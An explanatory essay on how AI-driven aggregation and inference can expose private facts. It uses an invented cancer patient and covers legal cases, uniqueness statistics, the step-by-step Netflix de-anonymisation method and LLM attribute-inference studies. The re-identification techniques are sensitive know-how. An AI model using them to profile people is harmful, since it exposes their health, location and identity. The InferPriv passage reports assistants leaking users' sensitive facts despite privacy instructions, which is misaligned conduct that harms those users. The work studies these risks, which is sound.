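# Does AI-driven aggregation of personal data make private information public?

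## Practical privacy and why scattered records protected it

Personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person, even if that person would not mind others knowing it. Aggregation means combining separate records of such data so that together they reveal more than each does alone. Shops, employers, courts and websites have long held these records, but combining them took clerks, travel and time, and many facts about people stayed private only because of that effort. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reduced the effort because software can now match records across databases, infer unstated facts from ordinary writing, and search the web for a particular person. It is therefore an open question whether a fact is still private if nobody disclosed it but somebody could now work it out.

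Joan Pruitt is an invented woman of 52. Her gym's app records visits four mornings a week until March, then once a fortnight, then not at all. In April she asks on a gardening forum, where she posts as "heronwater", which gloves suit people with numb fingertips, and a week later she mentions that everything tastes of metal. County property records show that she added her daughter to the deed of her house in May. Her supermarket loyalty account lists ginger sweets, a thermometer, unscented soap and two soft cotton caps. Each record could have an ordinary explanation, such as a new job, a cold spring or routine estate planning. But if all four were put in date order under her name, many readers would guess that she is having chemotherapy. They might be wrong (she could be shopping for a sister), but the combined records give them some reason to think so, even though Pruitt never told any of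 the four record keepers about an illness.

Little of this was secret. A fact is secret when the people who know it keep it from everyone else, by a lock, a password or a duty of confidence. Anyone could have asked the county for the deed or read the forum online. The gym and the supermarket kept the other two records to themselves, but their staff could look at them and had no reason to. Pruitt was protected by practical obscurity, which means that finding and assembling the pieces took more effort than most people will spend. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, in an essay posted by Stanford CIS (2013), the law school's internet research centre, say explicitly that information protected in this way is not inaccessible. A determined searcher with the right tools can always find it, but the effort deters everyone else.

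Scattered records protect people by making searches expensive, and a rough calculation shows whom that stops. Suppose a salesman would pay $50 to learn that a household has a new serious illness, and that one household in a hundred has one. Checking a random household is then worth 50 cents to him, which is less than a trip to a county office costs. Only someone who already suspected something about Pruitt would bother. Obscurity was strong protection against people searching without suspicion, though always weak against a suspicious relative or a hired detective. The strong protection disappears first when a search that used to take an afternoon can be done for a few cents.

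### The rap sheet case

The idea entered American law through the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI held "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people. Each listed a date of birth, a physical description and a history of arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment, compiled from reports by police forces around the country. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press requested the records of four members of the Medico family, whose company the Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described as dominated by organised crime. They used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. The FBI refused, then released three of the files after the men had died. The Reporters Committee's own history dates the lawsuit to 1979. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court ten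 years later, the dispute covered only the parts of Charles Medico's file that were already matters of public record.

The requesters argued that arrests, convictions and sentences are public events recorded by courts, so a person has almost no privacy interest in a list of them. The Court of Appeals had called that interest minimal at best. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FBI, and Justice Stevens, writing for seven of them, rejected the argument as a "cramped notion of personal privacy". He reasoned that almost every fact about a person is known to somebody, so privacy must include control over how widely a fact is known. If the histories had been freely available, the government would have had no reason to spend money collecting and indexing them, and the requesters would not have needed FOIA to get them. Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that a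 diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. State practice supported this distinction, since 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events in them were public. Stevens also noted that the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80, long after people would otherwise have forgotten what was in it.

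The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. Stevens noted that what privacy means under FOIA is a separate question from what it means in the Constitution or in a civil suit. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but not with a blanket rule for all rap sheets, and gave the example of a congressional candidate recently convicted of tax fraud. The decision also left the compilation intact, so it kept Medico's record from his neighbours and the press but not from the state. The phrase "practical obscurity" came from the government, which held all 24 million files and went on sharing them with police forces, courts and certain licensed industries. Twelve years earlier, in *Whalen v. Roe*, the same court had let New York keep a central computer file of everyone who obtained certain prescription drugs, while acknowledging that such files threaten privacy.

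Medico's case also differs from Pruitt's. Each true entry on a rap sheet was already on record at some police station or courthouse, whereas no office had recorded that Pruitt was ill. The 1989 decision strongly supports the claim that compiling public facts can invade privacy, but it leaves open how to treat a fact that exists only as a conclusion drawn from other facts.

### Aggregation as a harm of its own

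The law professor Daniel Solove has done much of the work on that gap. Solove (2002) argued that public records that are harmless individually add up to a "digital biography". *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006) classifies privacy problems by the activity that causes them. The Open Rights Group's summary of the article, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, lists his four groups: collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading people's lives directly. Aggregation belongs under processing, so somebody can do the harm without collecting any new records or telling anyone the result. A rule that covers only collection and disclosure would miss it.

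Solove argues that aggregation is a harm because combined data can show things that a person "did not expect would be known about her" when she gave up each piece. Pruitt let the gym log her visits because she had a reasonable idea of what the log would show, and she was right until somebody combined it with her shopping records. Solove's own example, quoted in Techdirt's *Privacy Is Not Secrecy* (2011), involves only two purchases. A book about cancer suggests an interest in the disease, and people buy wigs for many reasons, but someone who buys both is probably in treatment.

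He distinguishes aggregation from two related concepts, identification and increased accessibility. Identification ties data to a particular person. A company may hold a detailed file that it never connects to anyone's daily life, while a guard at a checkpoint may know exactly who someone is and nothing else. Increased accessibility makes facts that were already public easier to reach. The Open Rights Group lists the Medico case under both aggregation and increased accessibility, which seems fair. The FBI's computer mostly added convenience, though a reader can learn something from a run of eleven arrests that no single arrest would show.

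Solove argues on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy (2024), that what people now call AI inference is not new, but a "vast acceleration" of the problem he described twenty years earlier. Communications of the ACM's *Privacy in the Age of AI* leans the other way. It sorts 321 documented AI privacy incidents by Solove's scheme and counts aggregation among the risks that AI's distinctive capabilities can create, rather than those that its need for data only worsens. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a collection of reported controversies can establish that a kind of harm occurs, but not how often, or whether older software would have done the same damage more slowly. A large enough fall in the cost of searching can also change who gets searched for, even if the method is old.

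Governments reached the same insight while protecting their own files. American intelligence agencies have long argued that they may withhold an unclassified, harmless-looking document because a hostile analyst could combine it with other fragments to complete a picture. This is called the mosaic effect, and courts hearing FOIA cases have often deferred to the argument. Fragments can be combined this way. For example, the security researcher Ralph Langner matched control screens visible in photographs from a 2008 presidential visit to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant to the structure of the equipment encoded in the Stuxnet malware. But the argument has no natural limit, because any page might be the missing piece and a judge cannot see which pieces the adversary holds. The term has since been applied to personal data (and, in a separate line of cases, to police searches), where the same difficulty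 arises. If something as ordinary as a pair of cotton caps can be the revealing detail, nobody can list the sensitive facts in advance and protect only those.

### Obscurity online

Practical obscurity in the Medico sense depended on distance and on paper in basements. The web has neither, and some scholars concluded that obscurity had died there. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, argued that it had changed form. On their definition, information is obscure online if it lacks one or more of four things that an observer needs in order to discover or understand it:

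- search visibility, meaning that a search engine can find it;
- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way;
- identification, meaning that something ties it to a particular person;
- clarity, meaning that an outsider can tell what it is about.

The result is a scale of obscurity. A blog that only invited readers can open, and that search engines cannot index, sits near the obscure end. A Twitter account with a first name and a blurry photograph is searchable and open to all, but still slightly obscure, because only some readers will know whose it is or catch the references. Pruitt's forum posts are also searchable and open to all, but "heronwater" is not her name, and a question about gloves does not look like a medical disclosure. Because the importance of each factor varies with the setting, Hartzog and Stutzman decline to give the factors fixed weights,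 which makes the scheme easy to apply but hard to use to settle a dispute.

There is evidence that people rely on obscurity for privacy. Estimates have put 80 to 99 per cent of the web beyond the reach of general search engines, and fieldwork by danah boyd found teenagers writing messages that friends read one way and parents another. Courts have disagreed about whether to protect this obscurity. In 2002 a federal court in Puerto Rico held that putting a photograph online makes it accessible to the public "no matter how many protectionist measures may be taken". In 2009 New Jersey's highest court gave weight to obscurity in a case about property records. Anyone could read the records at the county clerk's office, but a company wanted them in bulk for a searchable database. The court ordered social security numbers removed first because the database would have ended the records' practical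 obscurity.

Hartzog and Stutzman cite the legal scholar Heidi Reamer Anderson, who defends the rule that there is no privacy in public and considers some loss of obscurity minor compared with the benefits of openness. They reply that she treats obscurity as a lucky by-product of disclosure, whereas people rely on it when they choose what to disclose. This claim about behaviour is empirical and fairly plausible, but it does not show that the law should protect the obscurity people rely on.

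Two of the four factors, identification and clarity, depend on what the observer knows, a further weakness that mattered less in 2013. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read, summarise and reason about unstructured writing, applies a great deal of background knowledge to a stranger's post about numb fingers.

### Linking, inferring and searching

Getting from Pruitt's records to her illness takes three different operations, and they can fail separately.

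Linking joins records that concern the same person. If Pruitt gave the gym and the supermarket the same email address, matching the records is easy. Otherwise the match may rest on quasi-identifiers, facts such as a postcode or a birth date that do not name a person but help single one out in combination. Data brokers link records as a business, gathering personal data mostly from sources other than the people concerned and then selling it. *Brokering Safety*, by Chinmayi Sharma, Thomas Kadri and Sam Adler, describes how an abuser can use brokers to find a victim who has moved house and changed her name, with one search and a few dollars. Removing names gives weak protection against someone with the right background knowledge. In its Medico opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled an earlier case about disciplinary summaries at the Air Force Academy, in which a fellow cadet might still recognise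 the man even with the names blacked out. Linking also sometimes joins records of different people, and even in 1989 some rap sheets contained entries about others with similar names.

Inferring means drawing a conclusion that no record states. Concluding from caps, ginger and numb fingers that the woman is having chemotherapy is an inference, and it can be false even when every record behind it is accurate and belongs to her.

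Searching for an identity instead starts with an account or a text and tries to find the person behind it. Pruitt's forum posts are pseudonymous, meaning they carry a stable label that is not her real name. The stable label is useful to her friends on the forum, but it also lets a stranger find years of her small remarks together. A person could go through them by hand, and an agent can do it too. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as web searches, to complete a task. Attaching a real name to the posts is called re-identification. Without it, the remarks about gloves and metal never reach Pruitt's file.

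### What "effectively public" could mean

Someone who says that AI has made a private fact effectively public may mean that anyone can learn it cheaply. For example, a landlord could type in Pruitt's name, pay a few dollars and get a reliable answer. If the account in *Brokering Safety* is right, many Americans' home addresses are already about this easy to buy, but whether the same is true of their illnesses is a separate question.

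The claim may instead be that a powerful holder of data can learn the fact, while ordinary people cannot. A supermarket chain or a tax authority might work out that Pruitt is ill and keep the conclusion to itself. Similarly, after the Justice Department won the 1989 case, the government had access to Charles Medico's criminal history, if he had one, and the public did not. "Public" is an odd word for information held this way, but a person whom an insurer or a police force has quietly classified may not care much whether the neighbours know too.

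The claim may also mean only that anyone can guess the fact with useful accuracy. This version is the easiest to satisfy, but also the easiest to overrate. A stranger who guesses that an eighty-year-old man needs reading glasses will usually be right but will have learned nothing about him in particular, because the guess is no more accurate than the base rate, which is how common the characteristic is before anyone looks at the evidence. How much more accurate a guess has to be depends on its use. An advertiser can make money from guesses about illness that are right one time in five, but an employer who acts on the same guesses turns away four healthy applicants for every sick one.

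## How a few ordinary facts single out one person

Suppose Joan Pruitt's gym sells its attendance records after deleting the names. Each record still includes postcode, sex and date of birth, because a buyer studying fitness habits would want them. Thousands of people share her postcode, and about a million Americans share her birthday. We can tell whether the three facts together single her out by counting the people who share all three. Researchers did most of this counting between 2000 and 2021, before LLMs were in wide use.

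### Counting in bits

One bit of information halves the number of people a description could fit. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and halving that number 33 times leaves fewer than one, so roughly 33 bits are enough to single out anyone on Earth. A fact that is true of a fraction p of people supplies −log₂ p bits, so rarer facts supply more.

A primer by EFF, the American digital-rights group, calculates how many bits of identifying information some ordinary facts supply. A star sign, shared by one person in twelve, supplies 3.6 bits, and a birthday without the year supplies 8.5. In 2007, living in the Beverly Hills postcode 90210, which had 21,733 residents, supplied 18.2 bits. Living in 40203, a part of Louisville, Kentucky, with 452 residents, supplied 23.8. So anyone who knew that a stranger lived in 40203 and had a birthday on 2 January already had 32.3 bits, and learning the stranger's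 sex would probably have been enough to identify them.

Bits add up like this only if the facts are independent. Someone who already knows a person's birthday learns nothing from their star sign, and someone who knows only that the birthday is in December learns 1.6 bits from "Capricorn" instead of 3.6. Similarly, if chemotherapy explains why Pruitt bought both ginger sweets and soft cotton caps, an observer who has seen one purchase learns less from the other.

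A searcher who knows that Pruitt is American needs fewer bits, about 28.3 for a population of 340 million. The United States has about 33,000 postcode areas, an 80-year span contains 29,200 birth dates, and there are two recorded sexes, which makes 1.9 billion combinations, or 0.18 people per combination. If Americans were spread evenly and at random over the combinations, the chance that nobody else shared Pruitt's would be e to the power −0.18, about 84 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent would share a combination with someone else, even though there are more than five combinations for every American, because a random spread puts some people in the same one.

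The evenly spread combinations supply 30.8 bits of information. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives a total of 29.7 bits but notes that the sum treats the facts as independent, though they are not quite independent. Both figures are only slightly more than the 28.3 bits needed to single out one person.

### Why 87 per cent became 63

The best-known estimate comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which reported that postcode, sex and full date of birth probably made 87 per cent of Americans unique. Hayes (2014), a columnist for *American Scientist*, got the same figure by assuming that people were evenly spread across these categories and using round numbers (300 million people, 30,000 postcodes, a century of birth dates). The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because Sweeney counted in a different way.

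Sweeney took 1990 census totals for each postcode, split into age bands, and compared the number of residents in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. The band from 19 to 24, for example, covers six years, so it has 365 × 6 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If a postcode had 4,380 or fewer residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise she counted none. By this method, 216 million of the country's 248 million people were likely to be unique.

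This rule can count too many people or too few. When 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37 per cent have a combination that nobody else shares, yet the rule counts all of them as unique. With one more resident, it counts none of them, though the true share barely changes. Since most of the population lived in bands below the limit, the rule should overcount overall.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, avoided the problem by calculating how many people would actually have a combination to themselves. He used the 2000 census, which gives the number of males and females of each single year of age in 33,233 postcode areas, and assumed that births fall evenly across the year. He found that 63 per cent of people would be unique, or 61 per cent with 1990 data. Golle said he could not explain why his result differed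 from Sweeney's because he lacked details of her method, but guessed that the coarser age data available by postcode in 1990 might be partly responsible. Her counting rule seems the likelier cause. His figure is also well below the 84 per cent calculated for an evenly spread population, because real people are concentrated in populous postcodes and large age groups, where they are more likely to share a combination with someone else.

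Golle's more detailed results show that being unique depends mostly on the exact birthday. With only the month and year of birth, the share of unique people falls from 63 per cent to 4.2 per cent, and with the year alone it falls to 0.2 per cent. If a data release gives the county instead of the postcode, only 15 per cent are unique, but 44 per cent are in a group of five or fewer. The risk is fairly flat up to about age 50 and then climbs quickly, so Pruitt, at 52, is already past the point where it starts to rise. Golle advised anyone willing to lie to stay anonymous to claim to be a 21-year-old man from Camp Pendleton, California, a description shared by 4,099 others.

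### Being unique and being named

A record can be unique without anyone knowing whose it is. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, accused privacy advocates and members of Congress of confusing a unique record with an identified person in *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011). You can recognise somebody you have seen before without knowing his name. To identify the person behind a unique record, a searcher needs a second source that links the same facts to names. Even an unusual favourite colour identifies nobody unless there is also a list of named people and their favourite colours.

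ITIF is right about this, but the second source was cheap for postcode, sex and birth date. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave those three facts and the name and address for each of 54,805 voters. Hospital records released for research had no names but included the same three facts. Sweeney joined the two in 1997 and found the hospital records of William Weld, a former governor of the state. Hayes reports that Weld confirmed they were his.

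A later test gives a better idea of how often this works. The Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' genetic data along with whatever else they choose to reveal. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of the 1,130 profiles Sweeney's team examined gave all three facts, and the team put names to 241 of those, or 42 per cent. The Personal Genome Project confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right, if nicknames counted as matches. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own project, puts the accuracy at 84 to 97 per cent. Precision, the share of identifications that are correct, was therefore high, but recall, the share of identifiable people who are correctly identified, was much lower. On Golle's figure, about 365 of the 579 should have been unique, and presumably many of the people Sweeney missed were not in any named list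 she had.

An employer or an abusive ex-husband needs the person's name, but some users of data do not. Hayes points out that an advertiser can make good use of a nameless profile of someone's interests, and may even prefer one because fewer laws apply to it.

### Gaps in the data

Companies and some statisticians also objected that a released dataset usually covers only some of the population, so a match in it might belong to a stranger who shares the same details. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones made the related point about the Weld case that nobody can prove a combination of details is unique without a complete register of the population, and voter lists leave out everyone who has not registered.

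Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, built a statistical model to estimate how likely it is that only one person in a population has a given combination of characteristics. The model uses a sample to estimate how common each characteristic is and which ones tend to occur together, for example that breast cancer is far more common in women. It then estimates p, the probability that a random person has the combination. The chance that nobody else in a population of n people has it is (1 − p) to the power n − 1. They tested the model on 210 populations built from census and survey data, often fitting it to only 1 per cent of the records. When the model gave a probability above 95 per cent that someone was unique, it was wrong about 7 per cent of the time on average.

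For Weld, the model gives a 58 per cent chance that he was the only man with his postcode and birth date. Sweeney's match was more likely to be right, at 77 per cent, because a searcher who finds two candidates still picks the correct one half the time. If the hospital file had also listed his five children, the figure would have been 99.8 per cent. This largely answers the objection about incomplete data, since a few more facts can remove most of the doubt that missing records leave.

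The paper's most quoted result is that 15 demographic facts would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans. That figure was calculated for Massachusetts, and it shows that people would be unique to someone who already held all 15 facts, correctly recorded. To put a name to a record, a searcher would still have to find the same facts attached to names. Files with that many facts do exist, and Rocher and colleagues mention one from the data broker Experian with 248 per household. The model also assumes that the released records are a fair sample of the population, or have been corrected to be one.

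### Four places and times

People enter their birth dates and postcodes on forms, but a phone produces identifying facts without anyone entering anything. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of location records for 1.5 million people, accurate only to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Making the records coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only as about the tenth root of the resolution. By that formula, records ten times coarser would still single out about four fifths as many people.

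Critics replied that a crowd of 1.5 million is small. One of them, Khaled El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only 1 per cent of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method on records of a million people. In a subset of 200,000, two points singled out 86 per cent. From that subset, the method predicted 30 per cent for the full million, but the true figure was about 70. The method failed because it assumes that everyone who is not unique shares an identical record with exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate. In their own simulation of 60 million people, four points singled out 93 per cent, though that figure depends on patterns from one dataset holding at national scale. The lower bound they could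 derive mathematically is much lower, at 22 per cent for four points, but rises to 87 per cent with a fifth.

*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) also supports this. In its data on the movements of 100,000 people in Japan, one point singled out about 13 per cent of them, and two points singled out about 97 per cent.

All these studies pick the "known" points at random from the same records they then match them against. That measures how distinctive people's movements are, but an outsider usually knows a less varied set of points. Someone who knows about four of Pruitt's gym visits has four points at a single place, many of which Pruitt shares with the other morning regulars, so knowing about one dental appointment might do more to single her out.

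### The Netflix method

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed. When asked whether this threatened anyone's privacy, Netflix said that it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that these measures gave little protection.

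Suppose a colleague has learned over several lunches about eight films that Pruitt watched, roughly when she watched them and what she thought of them. The method then has three steps:

1. Compare the eight films with every record in the dataset. A record scores for each film it shares with the list, and scores more if the rating and the date are close.
2. Give rare films extra weight. The weight is one divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
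3. Take the record with the highest total, but accept it only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise report no match.

The last step is needed because Netflix had published only about one subscriber in eight, so the best-scoring record could easily belong to a stranger with similar taste. To test this step, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the person's record and ran the search again, and the method usually found no match, as it should.

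Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of subscribers, even with two ratings completely wrong and the dates up to two weeks off. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68 per cent. Without dates, eight films, six of them correct, were enough for 84 per cent, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated. Older methods, including Sweeney's, started from a fixed list of quasi-identifiers, but this one didn't, since any film could help. The lack of a fixed list also undermined k-anonymity, which makes each record share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others.

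Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the Netflix data against a named source, the public ratings of only a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, because the site's terms of service limited how much they could collect. They found two matches, one 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up and the other 15. For nearly everyone else the gap was no more than two. The two matches are very convincing, although nobody confirmed them. Narayanan and Shmatikov used one to guess at a man's politics and religion from films he had never rated in public. But the experiment gives no idea of how many subscribers an outsider could have named, as they acknowledge. Farzanehfar and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as showing that close to 90 per cent of people in the Netflix data "could be re-identified", which confuses being unique in the data with being named.

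The method also needs data that is already in columns. A film has the same title in both sources, and ratings and dates are in standard formats, so a computer can compare two records without understanding either. An earlier study by Dan Frankowski and colleagues did match users of a film forum to their private ratings, but it relied on the film titles in their posts, which are easy to pick out of a sentence. Pruitt's posts as "heronwater" contain no details that are so easy to extract. To score them, someone would have had to read years of remarks about gloves and cold springs, work out that the writer was a woman in her fifties with a grown-up daughter, and then do the same for every named candidate. Nobody would do that for a whole gardening forum. Ordinary posts were therefore largely impractical to match until LLMs could do the reading. Matching systems built on LLMs now outperform the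 Netflix method.

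## How models infer facts that nobody disclosed

Ordinary remarks usually carry information about their writers, so a stranger can learn about the members of a gardening forum by having an LLM read all of it. Attribute inference means predicting a personal characteristic, such as home city, income or health, from other data. It works by combining clues, most of which are inconclusive on their own.

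### One post, three clues

On the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, Joan Pruitt posts as "heronwater": "Car needs washed, so I took the T in yesterday. Plenty of seats with the schools off for deer season." She doesn't name a place, but the details suggest Pittsburgh. People in both Boston and Pittsburgh call their trains the T. "Needs washed", without "to be", is common in western Pennsylvania and parts of the Midwest and rare in New England. Many Pennsylvania schools close on the Monday after Thanksgiving, which was for decades the first day of deer hunting.

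An observer can start with the number of Americans who live in each place, then multiply it by how often people there would write each remark compared with other Americans. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability. The multipliers below are invented.

| | Pittsburgh area | Boston area | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents per 1,000 Americans | 7 | 14 | 979 |
| "needs washed" | × 10 | × 0.1 | × 1 |
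| "the T" | × 50 | × 200 | × 1 |
| schools off for deer season | × 10 | × 0.1 | × 1 |
| Product | 35,000 | 28 | 979 |
| Probability | 97% | 0.1% | 3% |

On its own, "the T" would have pointed to Boston, which has more people and more train passengers. Adding "needs washed" puts Pittsburgh ahead at 74 per cent, and adding the school closure for deer season raises that to 97 per cent. That figure is somewhat too high, because multiplying treats the clues as independent, and someone in rural Pennsylvania is likely both to use the dialect and to live where schools close for hunting. People also keep their dialect when they move away, so it doesn't always show where they live now.

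An LLM learns the associations in a table like this from its training text, including some that few human readers would know. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), someone complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

### From Facebook likes to forum posts

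Before LLMs, researchers had to estimate the multipliers from people who had already disclosed the trait in question. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Facebook profiles and the pages they had "liked", about 170 each. The researchers reduced these likes to 100 or fewer summary patterns, fitted a regression to predict each trait from them, and tested it on volunteers left out of the fitting.

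The model distinguished Black from white Americans with 95 per cent accuracy, Democrats from Republicans with 85 per cent, and gay from straight men with 88 per cent. It did worst, at 60 per cent, at predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21. Most of the clues were indirect. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular but only moderately informative pages, such as Britney Spears's. Liking a page about curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason.

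The 88 per cent means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88 per cent of the time, not that 88 per cent of the men it picked out were gay. Predictions of quantities were also fairly rough. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.43 between predicted and actual income, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation between people.

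Staab and colleagues sampled 520 existing Reddit profiles instead of recruiting volunteers. The profiles contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, drawn from 381 of the site's topic forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording what they could tell about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They could see which forum a comment came from and could use search engines for the harder cases. They then gave only the comments to nine LLMs, without special training, and asked for three ranked guesses at each attribute.

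GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5 per cent of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2 per cent of the time. Its first guesses matched most often for sex (97.8 per cent), place of birth (92.7) and relationship status (91.5), then location (86.2), age (78.3), occupation (71.6), education (67.8) and income (62.5). The location result is the most impressive because the model had to name the place rather than choose from a list. Staab and colleagues estimate that the LLM cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time, so 112 hours of human work would take it 28 minutes.

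However, the figures measure agreement with human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true. The main test also used only labels those readers felt fairly sure of, which covered 1,066 of the 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes for each of 520 people), or about a quarter. Of the 1,184 labels the researchers originally assigned, 311 were in the easiest grade, where the writer had more or less stated the answer, and only 23 were in the hardest. The study is good evidence that an LLM could already replace a careful human reader in 2023, but it does not show how much an LLM could learn about a typical Reddit user.

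Newer systems look for any personal detail rather than a fixed list of eight attributes. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) present AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four LLM agents. One plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details, and one merges the results and resolves contradictions. They ran it on 250 very active Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 attributes per person, more than half of them about sensitive matters such as health or family troubles. In one illustration, a man's doubts about fitting into a small sports car give a clue to his height.

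Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes. AutoProfiler had given nearly all of them a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and the researchers agreed with every one of those. But they were judging from the same posts, so a joke or a lie that misled the system could have misled them too. A better test used the Twitter accounts of academics and doctoral students, whose details Du and colleagues could check against professional web pages. With GPT-5 as its model, AutoProfiler got 90 to 91 per cent of the attributes right. On invented profiles with known answers, it was also more accurate than Staab's simpler method with the same model, at 97.5 per cent against 78.2 on occupation and 78.9 against 68.4 on income. With the older GPT-4, profiling a Twitter account took about 30 seconds and cost about 59 cents, compared with roughly an hour's work for a human. AutoProfiler does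 not automatically attach a name to the account, which is a separate task.

### Photographs and conversations

Pictures can reveal personal information even if nobody is in them. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected Reddit images that mostly showed rooms and objects, and found that the best model correctly inferred 77.6 per cent of the owners' labelled attributes. In one case, GPT-4 used a football team's logo on a dormitory wall to infer that the room was in Wisconsin.

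By late 2026, an ordinary outdoor photograph was often enough to find the right part of a city. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 pictures from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly revealed the location. Gemini-3-Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, placed 25.7 per cent of them within a kilometre and 58.5 per cent within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents each. Climate, terrain and vegetation mostly helped narrow down the region, while small local details were more useful for identifying the neighbourhood. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports similar results on pictures from California, where GPT-5 placed 20 per cent within a kilometre and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 23 per cent.

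Systems built to locate photographs used to look better than general-purpose models, but *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they were partly recognising the photographer. The best of these systems placed 32.7 per cent of 4,536 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr within a kilometre of the correct location. Its reference database contained other pictures by many of the same people, and even some of the test pictures. When Jiang and colleagues removed all of these, its score fell to 12.1 per cent, behind two general-purpose models, Gemini-3.8-Flash at 24.3 and GPT-6.1-Sol at 17.2. So someone who has already posted many pictures with their locations is easier to place, but a general-purpose model can often locate a person's pictures without that history. The test sets in these studies overlap somewhat, so the results are not fully independent. The studies also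 mostly tested cheaper models, and the strongest ones may do better.

Models can infer much more than location from a collection of photographs. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 251 volunteers for ten photographs each and for the true answers on 12 attributes, including health, income and personality. Their system beat human analysts by 15 per cent on the more abstract attributes, and took three and a half minutes per person instead of eleven and a half. Because the volunteers supplied the answers themselves, this is a better test than labelling strangers on Reddit. But they deliberately chose photographs that hinted at their attributes, so ten random photographs from someone's phone would probably reveal less.

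People also tell chatbots things they would never post. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) studied this without real patients by having one LLM play a distressed user and another play the chatbot. The simulated user had a background from a national health survey and instructions to keep personal information private. Another model read each of the 240 conversations and could recover 33 to 41 per cent of a 21-item profile. When it offered an answer, its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental-health attribute, and the exposure was not concentrated in the longer ones. A simulated user may give clearer hints than a real person would, though the simulated users disclosed about as much overall as clients in real counselling transcripts.

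An AI assistant can also reveal private facts about its user, even when told not to. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five assistants notes on invented users, including records that pointed to one sensitive fact, and had them answer routine messages. In one example, an assistant replying to a travel coordinator asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator can infer it. A separate model tried to guess the sensitive fact from only the message and the reply. The researchers subtracted the rate at which it made the same guess when the notes contained no such records. When told to protect privacy, three of the assistants stated the fact outright in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but the separate model could still infer it in 16 to 25 per cent, allowing three guesses and five sample replies.

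### People who disclosed nothing

Even if Pruitt deletes her forum account, cancels her loyalty card and never talks to a chatbot, her daughter might ask one what to cook for a mother who can't taste anything. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey imagines a smart-home assistant that detects a husband coming home late every night and starts suggesting insomnia remedies for him, though he has never used the assistant.

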